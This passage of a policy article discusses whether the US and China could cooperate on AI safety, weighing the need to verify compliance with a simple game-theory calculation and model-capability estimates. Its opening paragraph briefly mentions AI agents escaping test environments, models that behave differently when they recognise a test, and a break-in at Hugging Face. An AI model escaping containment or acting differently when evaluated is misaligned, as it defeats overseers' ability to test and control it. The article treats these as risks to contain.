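Governments can reduce these risks by sharing procedures while keeping the most sensitive questions, answers and techniques to themselves. At the Brookings event, Sheehan suggested discussing how to build test environments that AI agents cannot escape, and how to test models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. After the Hugging Face break-in, both countries have an obvious interest in containing agents better, and sharing ways to do so would do little to help anyone build a weapon.

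### Is verification necessary?

MacCarthy and Schonander see no need to check compliance at this stage, because the two countries would be acting in parallel, with no agreement to enforce. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects arms control as a model for now. China Daily reports that he thinks there is too little data for such negotiations and that the two countries perceive the risks too differently. He would start with standards and guidelines.

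Most researchers who study verification consider it important to international agreements. Wasil and colleagues think governments are much more likely to agree on rules they can check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, calls verification essential, although some of the agreements it examined relied on voluntary compliance. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

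The disagreement depends partly on how much a country gains by following a rule alone. In the version of the two-country game without a race, a country that complied alone still prevented half of the harm, so complying left it better off whatever the other country did. Baker and colleagues describe a less favourable case, in which terrorists can get the same help from a rival's models. A country that makes its own models safe may then weaken its industry and remain almost as exposed as before.

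Suppose a lone complier spares each country only 1 unit of harm instead of 6, while the other numbers stay the same. The complier gives up 4 units to comply and gains 1, for a net loss of 3, while the other country gains 1. If both comply, each still gains 8. Each country is then better off complying only if the other is likely enough to comply too. If p is the chance that the other complies, complying is worth 8p - 3(1 - p) on average and not complying is worth p, so complying is better when p is above 30 percent. With these invented numbers, checks that fall short of proof could still be enough if they raised each country's estimate of p above 30 percent.

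The real situation probably lies between the two versions and is changing. As long as American models are clearly more capable, American safeguards alone can keep criminals from getting the most dangerous help for some months. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 15 percent behind American ones on test scores in early 2026, but only 3 percent behind by October. Test scores are an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities. But if the gap in those abilities is also closing, each country's safety will depend more on the other's safeguards, and each will have more reason to want them checked.
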